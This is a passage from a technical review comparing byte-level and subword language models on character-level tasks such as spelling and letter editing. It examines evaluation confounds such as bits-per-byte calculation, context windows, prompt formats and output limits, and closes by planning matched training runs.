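But the amount of training text predicts CUTE scores poorly among subword models. Llama 3.1 was trained on far more text than Olmo 3 but scored only 20.0. This is only a weak objection, because the answer format may have lowered that score, as discussed earlier. Still, something other than the amount of text must account for much of the difference between the two models.

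One possible explanation is the kind of text used. After pretraining, Olmo 3 was trained on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material. About 6% of it was instructions with answers and another 8% was worked reasoning, including puzzles whose answers a program can check. CUTE questions are instructions with a few worked examples, so this training could raise a model's score without teaching it any spelling. The Olmo 3 developers compared an intermediate version of this material with one that left out the instructions and reasoning. Training on the version that included them gave better results in every group of benchmarks, averaging 50.7 compared with 48.8. CUTE wasn't among the benchmarks, so the effect on character tasks is unknown.

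### How subword models learn spelling

Edman and colleagues note that a subword model can only infer the letters inside a token from context, so the scale explanation works only if ordinary text contains information about those letters.

Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, measured how much a model infers about the letters in its tokens. They trained a small subword model on about 13 billion tokens of web text, then trained classifiers to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contained a given letter. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifiers' accuracy rose slowly as the model saw more text, from 61.4% at the first checkpoint to 66.7% at the end of training. For GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy was 84.0%.

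Sato and Sasano then altered the text and the tokenizer to find out where this knowledge comes from. Some of it comes from the tokenizer. If BPE merges "b" and "c" early, a token ending in "b" will seldom come before one starting with "c", so the order of tokens gives some information about their letters. Accuracy was still 58.2% after Sato and Sasano replaced every letter in the text at random.

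English spelling provides another clue, since some letters rarely follow others within a word. With a tokenizer that cut words into three-letter pieces, the classifiers were at chance on pieces that began a word but reached 80.3% on later pieces. Meaning and grammar also help, since words such as "grab", "grasp" and "grip" have related meanings and share their first letters, and many past-tense verbs end in "ed".

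These results support a limited version of the scale explanation. Models learn something about letters from ordinary text, and larger models seem to learn more. But detecting an "r" in a token is a much weaker ability than locating it, and weaker still than moving it.

Minixhofer and colleagues cite *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) for the role of scale, but the paper reports on small models trained directly on 19 synthetic tasks, 12 of them on characters, such as removing a letter or reversing words. The tokens were random strings of equal length. Accuracy on the character tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. The rise came later with larger vocabularies or longer tokens.

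Another version still reads and writes tokens but can look up each token's letters through a small extra module. The table gives the training step at which character skills appeared, with 8,192 tokens of four characters each. Each step contained 64 exercises.

| Parameters | Ordinary subword model | With access to letters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | not within 750,000 steps | 77,000 |
| 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 |
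| 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 |

Larger models learned sooner, and so did models that could look up the letters, which matches the idea of "scale, but sooner". However, every training step consisted of practice on the tasks, and even the 150-million-parameter subword model needed about 5 million exercises. The study therefore shows the effect of more practice and more parameters, but provides little evidence about the effect of additional ordinary text. Cosma and colleagues argue that ordinary text contains almost no information about spelling, because writers don't mention what readers can see. Sato and Sasano's results suggest that this claim is too strong.

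Another way to teach spelling is to change how the tokenizer splits the training text. Sims, Foster and colleagues (*StochasTok*, 2025) randomly replaced some tokens with pairs of shorter ones, so that "example" might appear as "exam" and "ple". By default, this increases the number of tokens by at most about 10%. They took a 50-million-parameter model that had trained for 30,000 steps on ordinary tokens and trained it for 2,000 more with random splitting. They then fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions, such as which of four words has the most n's, and it answered almost all of them correctly. With the same extra training but no splitting, the model scored far lower.

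Training GPT-2 for 7,000 more steps on ordinary web text had no effect on how well it could learn these questions, while 7,000 steps on the same kind of text with random splitting helped a lot. Sims and colleagues used standard tokens for all the fine-tuning. How the extra text was tokenized therefore mattered far more than a modest increase in its amount. The Olmo 3 subword control might also have scored even higher if it had been trained on the same data with random splitting.

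### Faster learning or a higher ceiling

Each exercise probably helps a byte-level model more, because once it has learned how to insert a letter, it can apply the same rule to any word. A subword model must also learn how each word is spelled, and an exercise on "there" reveals little about the spelling of "berry". It has tens of thousands of tokens to learn about, while a byte-level model has only 256 bytes.

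Cosma and colleagues' results fit this account. The training step at which character skills appeared in their subword models grew roughly with the square root of the vocabulary size times the number of characters per token. The fine-tuning experiments by Edman and Fraser in the previous section also fit, since 500 exercises per task were enough for a small flat byte model but not for a subword model of the same depth.

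If the byte-level model leads after a given amount of practice, it may learn faster, or it may be able to reach a higher score however much practice both models get. The Bolmo result is compatible with either explanation. The table below gives two invented sets of learning curves that both pass through the measured CUTE scores. In each set, every equal amount of practice closes a fixed share of the gap between a model's current score and the highest score it can reach. Both sets assume that the two models would score 56.9 without practice and received the same amount of practice. Each cell gives the subword score, then the byte score.

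| Amount of practice | Same ceiling (95), bytes learn faster | Same speed, bytes have a higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 / 56.9 | 56.9 / 56.9 |
| As in the experiment | 72.9 / 78.6 | 72.9 / 78.6 |
| Twice as much | 82.2 / 87.9 | 74.5 / 80.8 |
| Ten times as much | 94.8 / 95.0 | 74.7 / 81.0 |

Ten times the practice would remove Bolmo's lead if bytes only speed up learning, but would leave it at about 6 points if bytes raise the best score a model can reach. The distinction matters because exercises are easy to generate, and ten times as many would still have been only 0.4% of the training mix.

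Studies of other models point in different directions. Cosma and colleagues' larger subword models did learn the character tasks eventually, which favors faster learning, though with artificial words and millions of exercises. Wang and colleagues, who gave both kinds of model CUTE-style practice, found a gap that closed very slowly with size:

| Task | Subword, 200 million parameters | Subword, 3 billion parameters | Byte, 200 million parameters |
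|---|---|---|---|
| Does the word contain this letter? (adjusted for guessing) | 67.2% | 78.6% | 99.2% |
| Insert a letter | 17.3% | 31.5% | 99.7% |
| Delete a letter | 24.1% | 41.1% | 99.4% |
| Swap letters | 4.0% | 18.0% | 99.5% |

Each model again had only one amount of practice, so the subword models' slow progress could reflect either a lower limit on their performance or a need for more practice.

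Bolmo's score of 78.6 is unlikely to be near the limit for byte-level models, because Edman and Fraser's much smaller flat model reached 97.5 after concentrated practice. They attribute Bolmo's lower score partly to the small share of exercises in its training data, which would make it harder for the model to retain what it learned. If they are right, two models have had equal practice only if their training data contained the same proportion of exercises as well as the same total.

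## Differences introduced by the evaluation

Changing only the test can reverse the ranking of two trained models. For example, the same subword model can beat a byte-level model at predicting code or lose badly to it, depending on how researchers split the code into windows. Scores on character tasks also depend on the prompt, the scoring rule and how much the model is allowed to write before it answers.

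### From loss per token to bits per byte

A model's loss on each unit of a text is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that unit. In full, the formula for BPB is

BPB = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The loss is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits. For a subword model with a known average loss per token, the formula becomes

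BPB = loss per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

In one evaluation by Maliyawala and Lisal, the subword model's average loss was about 2.217 nats per token. Dividing by 0.693 (ln 2) converts this to 3.198 bits per token, and dividing again by the validation text's average of 3.415 bytes per token gives about 0.94 bits per byte (BPB). One of their programs left out the second division and gave 3.198 as the BPB. The byte model scored 0.963 BPB in the final results, so the mistake would have made the subword model look more than three times worse.

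The number of bytes per token must be measured on the test text. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) reports a median of 4.6 bytes per token for news and 3.36 for C++ code across 80 models. Using the news figure for C++ would make the bits per byte about 27% too low.

Long documents can cause a similar error. If a model's context window cuts off half of a document, dividing the loss on the first half by the length of the whole document would halve the BPB. *TokEval* (2026) therefore counts only the part the model scored. It also takes byte lengths from the original text, because some tokenizers alter characters and so change the length of the decoded text.

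Maliyawala and Lisal's byte model can predict the first byte of a document, while their subword model has no prediction for the first token. This difference hardly matters, since correcting for it changed the gap between the models by at most 0.001 bits per byte.

Perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token, also depends on the tokenizer. Taylor and McCoy measured 4.10 for Mixtral 8x7B and 4.74 for Gemma 3 27B on the same text, where lower is better. But Mixtral's tokenizer splits that text into 11% more tokens than Gemma's does, which makes each one easier to predict. When they recalculated both perplexities using Llama 3's token count, Gemma had the slightly lower perplexity, 4.90 compared with 4.99.

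### Why BPB is not neutral between tokenizers

Even when BPB is calculated correctly, subword models start with a better (lower) score than byte models. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with untrained models that give every vocabulary entry the same probability. A byte model with 256 entries needs 8 bits per byte. A subword model with 24,114 entries needs 14.6 bits per token, but a token covers about 4.5 bytes of English web text, so its score is 3.24 BPB.

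An untrained subword model scores better in bits per byte (BPB) than an untrained byte-level model because BPE builds its vocabulary from frequent strings, so even randomly chosen tokens look more like English than random bytes do. Longer units alone don't give this advantage. If a tokenizer cut the text into blocks of equal length, with every possible block in its vocabulary, the untrained model would score 8 BPB, the same as the byte-level model.

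Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can meet three reasonable requirements at once: only the true probabilities get the best expected score, two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, and untrained models tie. Bits per byte (BPB) meets the first two. The requirements conflict because untrained models with different tokenizers already make different predictions. If text followed one such model's probabilities exactly, the first requirement would make that model win, so the models couldn't tie. BPB is still a good way to tell which model predicts a text better, but it doesn't show how much of the result comes from training the network.

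BPB can also make subword models look slightly worse than they are. A subword model can write the same string with different token sequences, but the usual calculation counts only the one that the tokenizer produces. According to earlier work that Schaeffer and Koyejo review, that sequence usually has almost all the string's probability, but it sometimes has less in unfamiliar text or long, complex words.

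A lower BPB is also weak evidence of better task performance. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared models with 85 tokenizers that had the same layers and were trained on the same documents. The correlation between BPB and accuracy ranged from −0.30 on a mathematics benchmark to +0.02 on a grammar benchmark. A strong correlation would be close to −1.

They explain this by dividing the bits needed for a correct multiple-choice answer into three parts: the bits needed to give any of the listed options, to choose the right one, and to write it in the expected form. Accuracy depends only on the second part. Across 49 released models, changing the tokenizer mainly affected the first.

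The test text can also favor one model. Zhang and colleagues found that their 27-billion-parameter byteified model had lower BPB than its subword original in every domain they tested (0.549 compared with 0.587 for English, for example). But most of the test text resembled the byte model's training data, so they don't treat this as evidence of better prediction. They consider the result on a separate Chinese sample the most credible (0.997 compared with 1.022).

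Comparing bits per byte between languages is harder still, because most Chinese characters take three bytes. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) suggests comparing bits per sentence on translations of the same text.

### Context windows

Maliyawala and Lisal tested their 350-million-parameter pair on code in four ways. The table gives the average context available to each model and the result in BPB.

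| Test | Byte model's context | Subword model's context | Result on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same span of text for both | 900 bytes | 900 bytes | Subword ahead, 0.600 to 0.656 |
| Similar limit in bytes, with the subword model also held to 512 tokens | 1,630 bytes | 900 bytes | No clear difference |
| Each model's own training length | 1,866 bytes | 900 bytes | Byte ahead by 0.024 |
| Fixed windows of 2,048 bytes | up to 2,048 bytes | up to 2,048 bytes | Byte ahead, 0.669 to 0.843 |

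Both models received the same text in fixed windows of 2,048 bytes, but this was unfair to the subword model. It had trained only on sequences of 512 tokens, and its small vocabulary of 8,000 entries splits code into short tokens, so a window of code averaged 1,154 tokens, more than twice the model's training length. The result of 0.843 therefore mostly reflects unfamiliar sequence lengths.

On ordinary text, the same windows averaged 531 tokens, barely over the limit, and the subword model's lead was almost the same as in the first test. Someone who ran only the fixed-window test could easily have concluded that byte-level models are especially good for code.

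Of the four tests, the one with equal spans best shows which model predicts code better from the same information. But it limits the byte model to less than half the context it trained on, so the test at each model's own training length is more useful for choosing between these two checkpoints. Neither test shows how a subword model trained on longer sequences would perform, and Maliyawala and Lisal did not train one.

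### Prompts, formats and scoring

A scoring mistake produced an even larger false lead for the byte model on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. Maliyawala and Lisal's program used only the first character of that word as the correct answer and left a space at the end of the prompt. The byte model scored 29.3% and the subword model 9.3%. When the answer was the whole word and the space before it, the scores were 23.6% and 24.0%, respectively.

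The faulty prompt, which ended in a space, probably suited the byte model because it normally writes one letter after a space. In most subword vocabularies, a space belongs to the same token as the word that follows it, so a prompt that ends in a space stops partway through a token.

Character tasks can have similar problems. A CUTE prompt contains an instruction, four worked examples and the question, followed by an opening quotation mark for the answer. Edman and colleagues discard anything after the closing quotation mark and require the rest to match the expected answer exactly. They mark "H-E-L-L-O" wrong where the examples call for "h e l l o", and they acknowledge that exact matching may lower some models' scores.

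Prompts and formats may have a very large effect on scores. In the comparison between the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) and a subword model of about 8 billion parameters, the subword model spelled 1.1% of words correctly. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) reports 91.5% on the same task for a subword model with 7.5 billion parameters and 97.3% for its byte-level model, AU-Net 2. The two subword models had different training data, but both used tokens, so tokenization alone can't explain the 1.1% score.

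Other researchers use different rules. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* gives three examples, ignores capitalization and stops at the first line break. Zhang and colleagues remove quotation marks and final periods, and decide for each type of task whether to ignore spaces. Ignoring spaces is harmless for an answer like "thebreb", but in the spelling task it would count "there" as correct, even though that only copies the word in the question.

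Spaces also affect how hard an answer is to write. Edman and colleagues repeated their letter tasks with random strings of consonants, which averaged 1.6 characters per token, compared with 5.4 for ordinary words. Like the subword model of Wang and colleagues, the models they tested did at least as well on random strings as on words. The exception was joining spaced letters into one string, where they sometimes turned "c q n r w" into "conquer".

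The comparison also depends on how the models learn the task. Maliyawala and Lisal's byte model was clearly better than the subword model at character tasks after both had been fine-tuned on them, but not when both saw only five examples in the prompt.

Guessing raises scores on some tasks. Four of CUTE's 14 tasks have two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50% on those and about 14% overall. A simple correction is

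corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

In *From Bytes to Ideas*, the subword model scored 66.7% on whether a word contains a given letter, and the byte model scored 59.8%. Correcting for the 50% expected from guessing lowers the scores to 33% and 20% and doubles the subword model's lead.

Invalid answers can distort an average. On one of the 14 tasks, BLT scored 55.9%, little better than guessing, while its subword counterpart scored zero, probably because its answers were in an invalid format. This gap adds 4 points to BLT's lead in the average over all 14 tasks.

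### The 27B byteification study

Zhang and colleagues published their conversion of Qwen3.8-27B in November 2026. The original vocabulary already included all 256 single bytes, so they deleted the longer tokens and kept the existing vectors for the bytes. This reduced the language model from 26.9 billion to 24.4 billion parameters. They then trained all the remaining weights further in two stages, using about 10²¹ FLOPs:

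- The first stage mixed a dictionary of 12,126 Chinese characters, a dictionary of words and general dialogue, to teach the model how bytes form characters.
- The second stage mixed Wikipedia text, dialogue and the word dictionary.

The loss covered 4.77 billion bytes, of which 54% were Wikipedia text. The original model generated the other training answers so that the byte version would learn to reproduce its behaviour.

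Zhang and colleagues tested both models on the same graphics card with the same software and numerical precision. But their study has no continued-training control. In the Bolmo experiment, such a control achieved about three quarters of the apparent gain on CUTE. The training data they describe does not include letter-editing exercises, so practice may matter less here, but the study provides no way to measure its effect.

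The table gives average scores for the original subword model, then the byte version. The second and third rows are averages of the published scores for individual tasks.

| Tasks | Answering immediately | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 CUTE tasks | 75.2 / 84.0 | 89.4 / 91.2 |
| The 8 CUTE tasks about letters | 61.1 / 74.9 | 90.9 / 92.1 |
| Inserting, deleting, replacing and swapping letters | 34.2 / 55.2 | 90.3 / 97.5 |
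| Chinese part of EXECUTE, 12 tasks | 81.6 / 93.9 | not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues' own Chinese tasks | 54.4 / 64.0 | 87.8 / 89.1 |

The choice of tasks alone changes the byte version's lead on immediate answers from 8.8 to 21 points. Studies differ in which tasks they use. Sims and colleagues, for example, use only the eight tasks about letters, while Zhang and colleagues' overall average also includes word tasks on which both models score well.

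### Reasoning and output limits

Reasoning is a confound because it lets a subword model spell out a word, which puts each letter in its own token, and then edit the letters. A test that allows reasoning therefore measures whether a model can solve the problem by any method, and removing reasoning brings the test closer to measuring how well the model handles letters directly. Comparing one model with reasoning to another without it could reverse the ranking, since the original model with reasoning did better on CUTE than the byte version without it.

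With reasoning, the byte version led by 1.8 points overall, or 26 more correct answers out of 1,400, in a single run with some randomness in the output. On the four letter-editing tasks, it still led by 7 points, about a third of its lead without reasoning, so it would be wrong to conclude that reasoning removes the benefit of bytes.

Answers left unfinished at the length limit also distort the average. Zhang and colleagues allowed the byte version 16,384 bytes and the original 4,096 tokens. At the original's average of 4.35 bytes per English token, its limit allowed about 9% more text, so the two limits were fairly even. Had both models been allowed the same number of units, the original would have had room for more than four times as much text as the byte version.

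The two models differed in which task made them reach the output limit more often. When choosing which of two words is spelled more like a third, the byte version reached the limit on 53 of 100 questions and the original on 33. The byte version scored 84.5% on this task without reasoning and 48% with it. On swapping words, the original reached the limit 23 times and scored 77%, while the byte version reached it 3 times and scored 96%. These scores partly measure whether the models finished their answers within the limit.

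On LongBench-v2, a long-document test, the byte version scored 11 points higher than the original when answering immediately. But the original reached the output limit on 48 of 117 questions and the byte version on 34, so Zhang and colleagues don't count the difference as evidence that the byte version is better.

The rule for choosing each unit can also favour one model. Byte models are more likely to get stuck in loops when they always take the most likely unit. In an earlier byte model that Zhang and colleagues tested on science questions, 34 of 198 answers filled the available space without reaching a conclusion. Choosing units with some randomness reduced this to 24 and raised accuracy from 54.0% to 60.6%. In the main study, they added a program to the byte version that prevents invalid byte sequences and stops loops, but they didn't add it to the original because they say it wasn't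 needed there.

### Chinese characters

The byte version's gains were larger in Chinese than in English. On EXECUTE, the score for swapping characters rose from 48.5% to 91.5%, and for inserting them from 65.5% to 99.5%. In Chinese Wikipedia, 64% of the original model's tokens are already single characters, so the larger gains are surprising if bytes help only by making characters visible.

The byte version also improved at inserting Chinese words, from 56% to 79%, and at swapping them, from 48.5% to 72%. Part of the gain may therefore come from the additional training in Chinese or from following the instructions better. A control model with continued training would help separate these explanations.

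Zhang and colleagues left out three Chinese EXECUTE tasks because the published questions contained no instructions. That decision is reasonable, but it increases the byte version's lead from 6.6 to 12.2 points. The original scored 63.5% on one of the excluded tasks and the byte version 15.5%, while both scored zero on the other two.

The byte version was worse at recalling facts about characters:

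| Task | Answering immediately, original / byte | Reasoning first, original / byte |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a character with the same pronunciation | 96.5 / 57.5 | 99 / 88 |
| Give the pronunciation | 98.0 / 91.5 | 99 / 88 |
| Count the strokes | 63.0 / 47.0 | 69 / 34 |

On the first task, 71 of the byte version's 85 wrong answers were option A, so its score could also depend on the position of the correct answer. Reasoning helped a great deal on that task, but it didn't eliminate the gap on any of the three tasks.

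Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model has to relearn each character as a sequence of three bytes and has not fully recovered what it knew. The original model could store a character's pronunciation in a single token's vector, whereas the byte version has to combine three bytes before it can retrieve it. Missing data is unlikely to explain the loss, since the character dictionary used in training included pronunciations.

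## Tests that hold the model's weights fixed

A subword model can be compared with itself, because its tokenizer keeps some strings whole and splits others almost into letters. It encodes "the" as one token, but usually splits a made-up string such as "bdj" into single letters or pairs. If the model edits made-up strings better than common words, the gap can't come from differences in parameters, training computation or training text, because the same weights produced both scores.

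Holding the weights fixed removes most of the confounds discussed so far, but the strings being compared can still differ. Random strings might be easier to edit than words, and the model has had far more training on some inputs than on others. The tests below keep progressively more of the string unchanged, and the last ones change only how the tokenizer splits it.

### Random strings and real words

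Almost every English word contains a vowel, so strings of consonants such as "bdj" are rare in the text that determines BPE's merges. Few merges apply to these strings, so BPE leaves them in short pieces.

The earlier comparison of words and random strings used a subword model with 400 million parameters. Wang and colleagues ran the same test on models with about 3 billion. Scores are in percent, and the first row is adjusted for guessing.

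| Task | Subword, words | Subword, random strings | Byte, words | Byte, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it contain this letter? | 78.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Insert a letter | 31.5 | 95.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Delete a letter | 41.1 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Replace a letter | 32.0 | 94.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Swap letters | 18.0 | 89.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

As with the smaller model, the subword model fails mostly on words. The byte model's lead on insertion shrinks from 68 points on words to 5 on random strings, and its lead on swapping shrinks from 82 to 10.5. Increasing the subword models' size from 200 million to 3 billion parameters didn't close their gap between words and random strings, which stayed at about 63 points for insertion, grew from 55 to 72 for swapping, and narrowed from 71 to 58 for deletion.

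Random strings may be easier for other reasons. They may be shorter, and a string without repeated letters needs only one insertion or deletion. The byte models are a limited control for this, because they score close to 100% on both words and random strings, which leaves little room for a difference in difficulty to show. Their few errors do suggest that random strings are easier. Across the four editing tasks and the four smaller model sizes, the byte models got about 0.5% of the word questions wrong and 0.04% of the random-string questions. It's hard to tell from so few errors how much the same advantage would help a model that starts at 31.5%.

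A familiar spelling could also interfere when the model has to write an altered word. Adding an "l" after every "t" in "little" gives "litltlle", and the model may write something closer to a real word instead. But this can't explain the first row of the table, where the model only answers yes or no to whether a word contains a letter. The subword model still did much better on random strings in that task, with its score rising from 67.2% to 99.0% at 200 million parameters.

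Practice is a less likely explanation. The CUTE-style exercises in Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning data may have included random strings. The worked examples in the prompts used ordinary words even when the question used a random string, so they were more like the word questions. Edman and colleagues also saw much the same pattern in 2024 in publicly released models that they did not fine-tune for CUTE.

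Splitting a word into two or three tokens may not help a model much with character tasks. In the same 2024 work, Edman and colleagues removed every question whose word took more than one token, and the median change in each model's accuracy was at most half a percent. They conclude that words split into several tokens are still hard. This is weak evidence, because they had chosen common words to avoid splits, and removing a few questions would hardly change an average. But splitting "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" would plausibly help little, since most of the letters are still hidden.

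### Amharic and ciphered English

Tokenizers split text in some real languages into small pieces, as they do with random strings. They keep single bytes in their vocabulary to represent any text, and use them when a script was too rare in the tokenizer's training data to get many merges. Amharic is written in the Ge'ez script, whose characters take three bytes each. In EXECUTE, Edman and colleagues found that an Amharic word averages 3.71 characters but 7.69 tokens, or about two tokens per character.

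Llama 3.3, a subword model with 70 billion parameters, averaged 96.4% on the Amharic tasks and 75.2% on the English ones. The difference is much larger without the tasks on spelling and whole words. The last column of the table averages Llama 3.3's published scores for inserting, deleting, replacing and swapping characters. The number of characters per token is an average over several models' tokenizers.

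| Language | Characters per word | Characters per token | Character edits, Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 3.71 | 0.48 | 96.4% |
| Chinese | 1.51 | 1.20 | 94.3% |
| Japanese | 1.54 | 1.22 | 79.5% |
| Korean | 3.38 | 1.25 | 58.0% |
| Hindi | 3.66 | 1.31 | 48.9% |
| Arabic | 4.63 | 1.90 | 32.5% |
| Russian | 5.06 | 2.14 | 29.2% |
| English | 4.04 | 3.05 | 36.3% |

Scores fall as tokens get longer, with English the only exception. Word length explains part of this, since most Chinese and Japanese words have only one or two characters to edit. But it doesn't explain why Llama 3.3 scored twice as high in Amharic as in Hindi, even though words in the two languages are almost the same length. The amount of training text doesn't explain it either, because Amharic was the rarest of the eight languages. Llama 3.3 also averaged over 95% across all tasks in Tamazight and Santali, two languages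 whose scripts probably hardly appeared in its training data.

The result doesn't hold equally for every model. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged only 41.9% in Amharic, compared with 62.1% in English, and spelled 0.9% of Amharic words correctly. On the four character edits, it scored 24% in both languages. The 32-billion-parameter version also had a slightly lower overall average in Amharic than in English, but it scored 67% on the edits, compared with 38% in English. Short tokens evidently help only if the model can also write the script, which in Amharic means producing the right three bytes for each character.

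Edman and colleagues suspect that the model scores high in Amharic because it lacks proficiency in the language and so has no bias towards real words. Edman and Fraser later attributed the scores to the tokenizer, which leaves the model working almost entirely on bytes. Two tests that Edman and colleagues had already run on English help distinguish between these explanations. In one, they used a simple cipher to replace each Latin letter with an Amharic one. In the other, they kept the Latin letters but fed them to Llama 3.3 as single bytes.

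| English text given to Llama 3.3 | Does it contain this letter? | Four letter edits | Four word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 75.7% | 36.3% | 95.6% |
| Single bytes | 82.8% | 47.6% | 4.4% |
| Ciphered into Amharic letters | 98.6% | 97.8% | 96.8% |

The cipher is a better test than random strings because it keeps the length of every word and the pattern of repeated letters. The score on letter edits still rose by more than 61 points, so the improvement doesn't depend on shorter or simpler strings. But the cipher breaks the words into bytes and makes them unrecognizable at the same time.

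Feeding English to the model as bytes changes only how the text is split. The score for letter edits rose by 11 points, with gains on all four kinds of edit, even though the unusual input badly disrupted the model. Its score for the same edits on whole words fell from 95.6% to 4.4%, and its answers contained random capitals, extra spaces and endless repetition. The improvement on letters is therefore good evidence that splitting helps, but a poor estimate of how much, because the gain would probably have been larger with less disruption.

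The remaining 50-point gap between the byte version and the cipher could come from this disruption or from the pull of familiar words. If the pull is responsible, it isn't an inevitable result of knowing English. Wang and colleagues' byte models had also learned English and still edited real words almost perfectly, though they had practice on such tasks.

### Splitting the same word differently

The most direct test gives a model the same text in ordinary tokens and then in single characters. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with three instruction-tuned subword models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The test works with any tokenizer that has single characters in its vocabulary. For example, " cat" can be one token, or a space followed by "c", "a" and "t". The models generally answered in ordinary tokens either way, so the change affected how they processed the prompt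 much more than how they generated the answer.

Llama 3.1 8B did better on two letter tasks when it received single characters. The first task was to count how often the most common letter occurs in a word. On 1,001 words that are each a single token in Llama's vocabulary, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5%. The second task was to write a series of words whose first letters spell a random five-letter string, and accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.4%.

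On CUTE, however, splitting the prompt into characters made all three models worse:

| Model | Ordinary tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0% | 52.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.3% | 49.6% |

These averages also include tasks on whole words. In the byte test on Llama 3.3, the overall score fell from 75.2% to 39.4% even though the score on every letter-editing task rose. The same may have happened here, but we can't tell without the scores for each task. The counting and acronym tasks also favor a different split, because Zheng and colleagues built them to find cases where one would help.

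Part of the difficulty is that the models had almost never seen text split into single characters. With text in this form, Llama 3.1 kept an average of 79% of its ordinary score across 20 benchmarks, and OLMo 2 kept 62%. Zheng and colleagues also gave Llama pairs of words, one spelled correctly but split into single characters and the other misspelled but in ordinary tokens. Llama picked out the misspelled word 55.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet it could repeat 92% of split words correctly, so it apparently recognized the words but treated the splits as typing errors. Since splitting usually lowers Llama's scores, a 7-point gain in counting probably understates how much seeing individual letters helped.

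According to *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026), when a subword model receives text split into characters, attention among each word's characters in the early layers rebuilds an internal representation of the whole word, and later reasoning depends on it. This would explain how subword models cope with split text. It also means that splitting the input doesn't turn a subword model into a byte-level one, because the rest of the network still relies on representations of whole words.

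Later results are less favorable to splitting. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the multiple-choice questions about letters that Sims and colleagues had introduced. They used up to three random splits per original token and left the weights unchanged. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 72.3%, a larger drop than on any of the six general benchmarks they tested in the same way. This shows that splitting tokens into more pieces doesn't always improve accuracy. However, random splits can leave multi-letter pieces such as "ution", so the test isn't quite the same as giving the model single characters.

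Unfamiliarity with split tokens again accounts for some of the loss. When Steger and colleagues also split some of the tokens in the prompt's ten solved examples, accuracy on split questions recovered to about 80%. Accuracy on questions in ordinary tokens also rose, from 83.8% to as much as 87.0%. When they instead fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on enough randomly split text, its accuracy stayed almost constant however finely they split the test questions, so seeing more of the letters at test time apparently gave it no advantage.

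In an extreme case, Sims and colleagues trained a small model to add numbers that it received one digit at a time. It was almost perfect on questions in that form but scored near zero when the same questions used ordinary tokens. A low score after a change of split can therefore reflect the splits the model was trained on rather than which units are better for the task. Training on random splits made another model almost perfect with every split they tried.

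### Letters or extra positions

Keeping the weights fixed keeps the parameters the same, but computation per character still grows with the number of tokens. According to the averages in EXECUTE, an Amharic word takes almost six times as many positions as an English one. In Edman and colleagues' random-string test, each character got more than three times as many positions as in ordinary words. An increase in accuracy could come from the letters, the extra positions, or having each letter in its own position, where attention can access it.

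The answer to the yes-or-no question about letters is equally short for words and random strings, so extra steps in writing the answer can't explain the subword model's improvement. But the question still takes more positions when it contains a random string, and those extra positions could explain the improvement.

Training on random splits can vary what a model knows about letters without lengthening the test inputs. Sims and colleagues used ordinary tokens for both fine-tuning and testing, so the models they compared had the same number of positions for each question. Models pretrained with random splitting still did far better than models pretrained without it, at both 50 million and 275 million parameters. After fine-tuning on finding short parts of words, the models pretrained with random splitting could also find parts longer than half the word almost perfectly. The other models did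 noticeably worse on these longer parts than on the short ones.

For questions like these, missing knowledge of the letters was a large part of the problem, and the model didn't need extra positions at test time to use that knowledge. However, the comparison does not hold the weights fixed, and random splitting makes the training sequences slightly longer, though by far less than bytes would.

Most of these questions require the model to recognize something about a word, not to edit it. Sims and colleagues also report large gains on CUTE, which includes edits, but they give only an overall result. Given Edman and Fraser's results on byte-level attention, separate positions may matter more for editing than for recognition, even for a model that knows how every token is spelled.

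## What a matched experiment needs

When a subword model does better on finely split words, the gain could come from the letters or from the extra positions. Separating the two requires training more than one new pair of models. By the budget identity, a flat byte model can match a subword model on only two of the three budgets (parameters, text and compute), so the third always remains a possible explanation. *SpaceByte* (Slagle, 2024) reports that MambaByte, a byte-level model, slightly beat a subword model of the same design at equal parameters and text, but used roughly four times as much compute.

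A small set of runs can narrow down why byte-level and subword models perform differently on character tasks. Each mismatch between the models then appears in some comparisons and not in others, and an explanation has to fit all the results.

### Six training runs

The 400-million-parameter subword model of Wang and colleagues is a convenient reference, with a backbone of 373 million weights and an average of 4.56 bytes per token. When a recipe moves to a different tokenizer, Limisiewicz and colleagues advise keeping the ratio of training bytes to parameters constant, rather than the ratio of tokens to parameters. At their ratio of about 60, this backbone should train on 22 billion bytes. All six models train on that same text, without token superposition or hashed n-gram tables. The figures below follow from Wang and colleagues' formulas.

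| Run | Layers and width | Backbone weights | Positions per byte | Layers per byte | Training FLOPs per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword | 20 × 1,280 | 373 million | 0.22 | 4.4 | 0.61 billion |
| Flat byte | 20 × 1,280 | 373 million | 1 | 20 | 2.90 billion |
| Small flat byte | 12 × 704 | 68 million | 1 | 12 | 0.63 billion |
| Looped subword | 20 × 1,280, five passes | 373 million | 0.22 | 21.9 | 2.74 billion |
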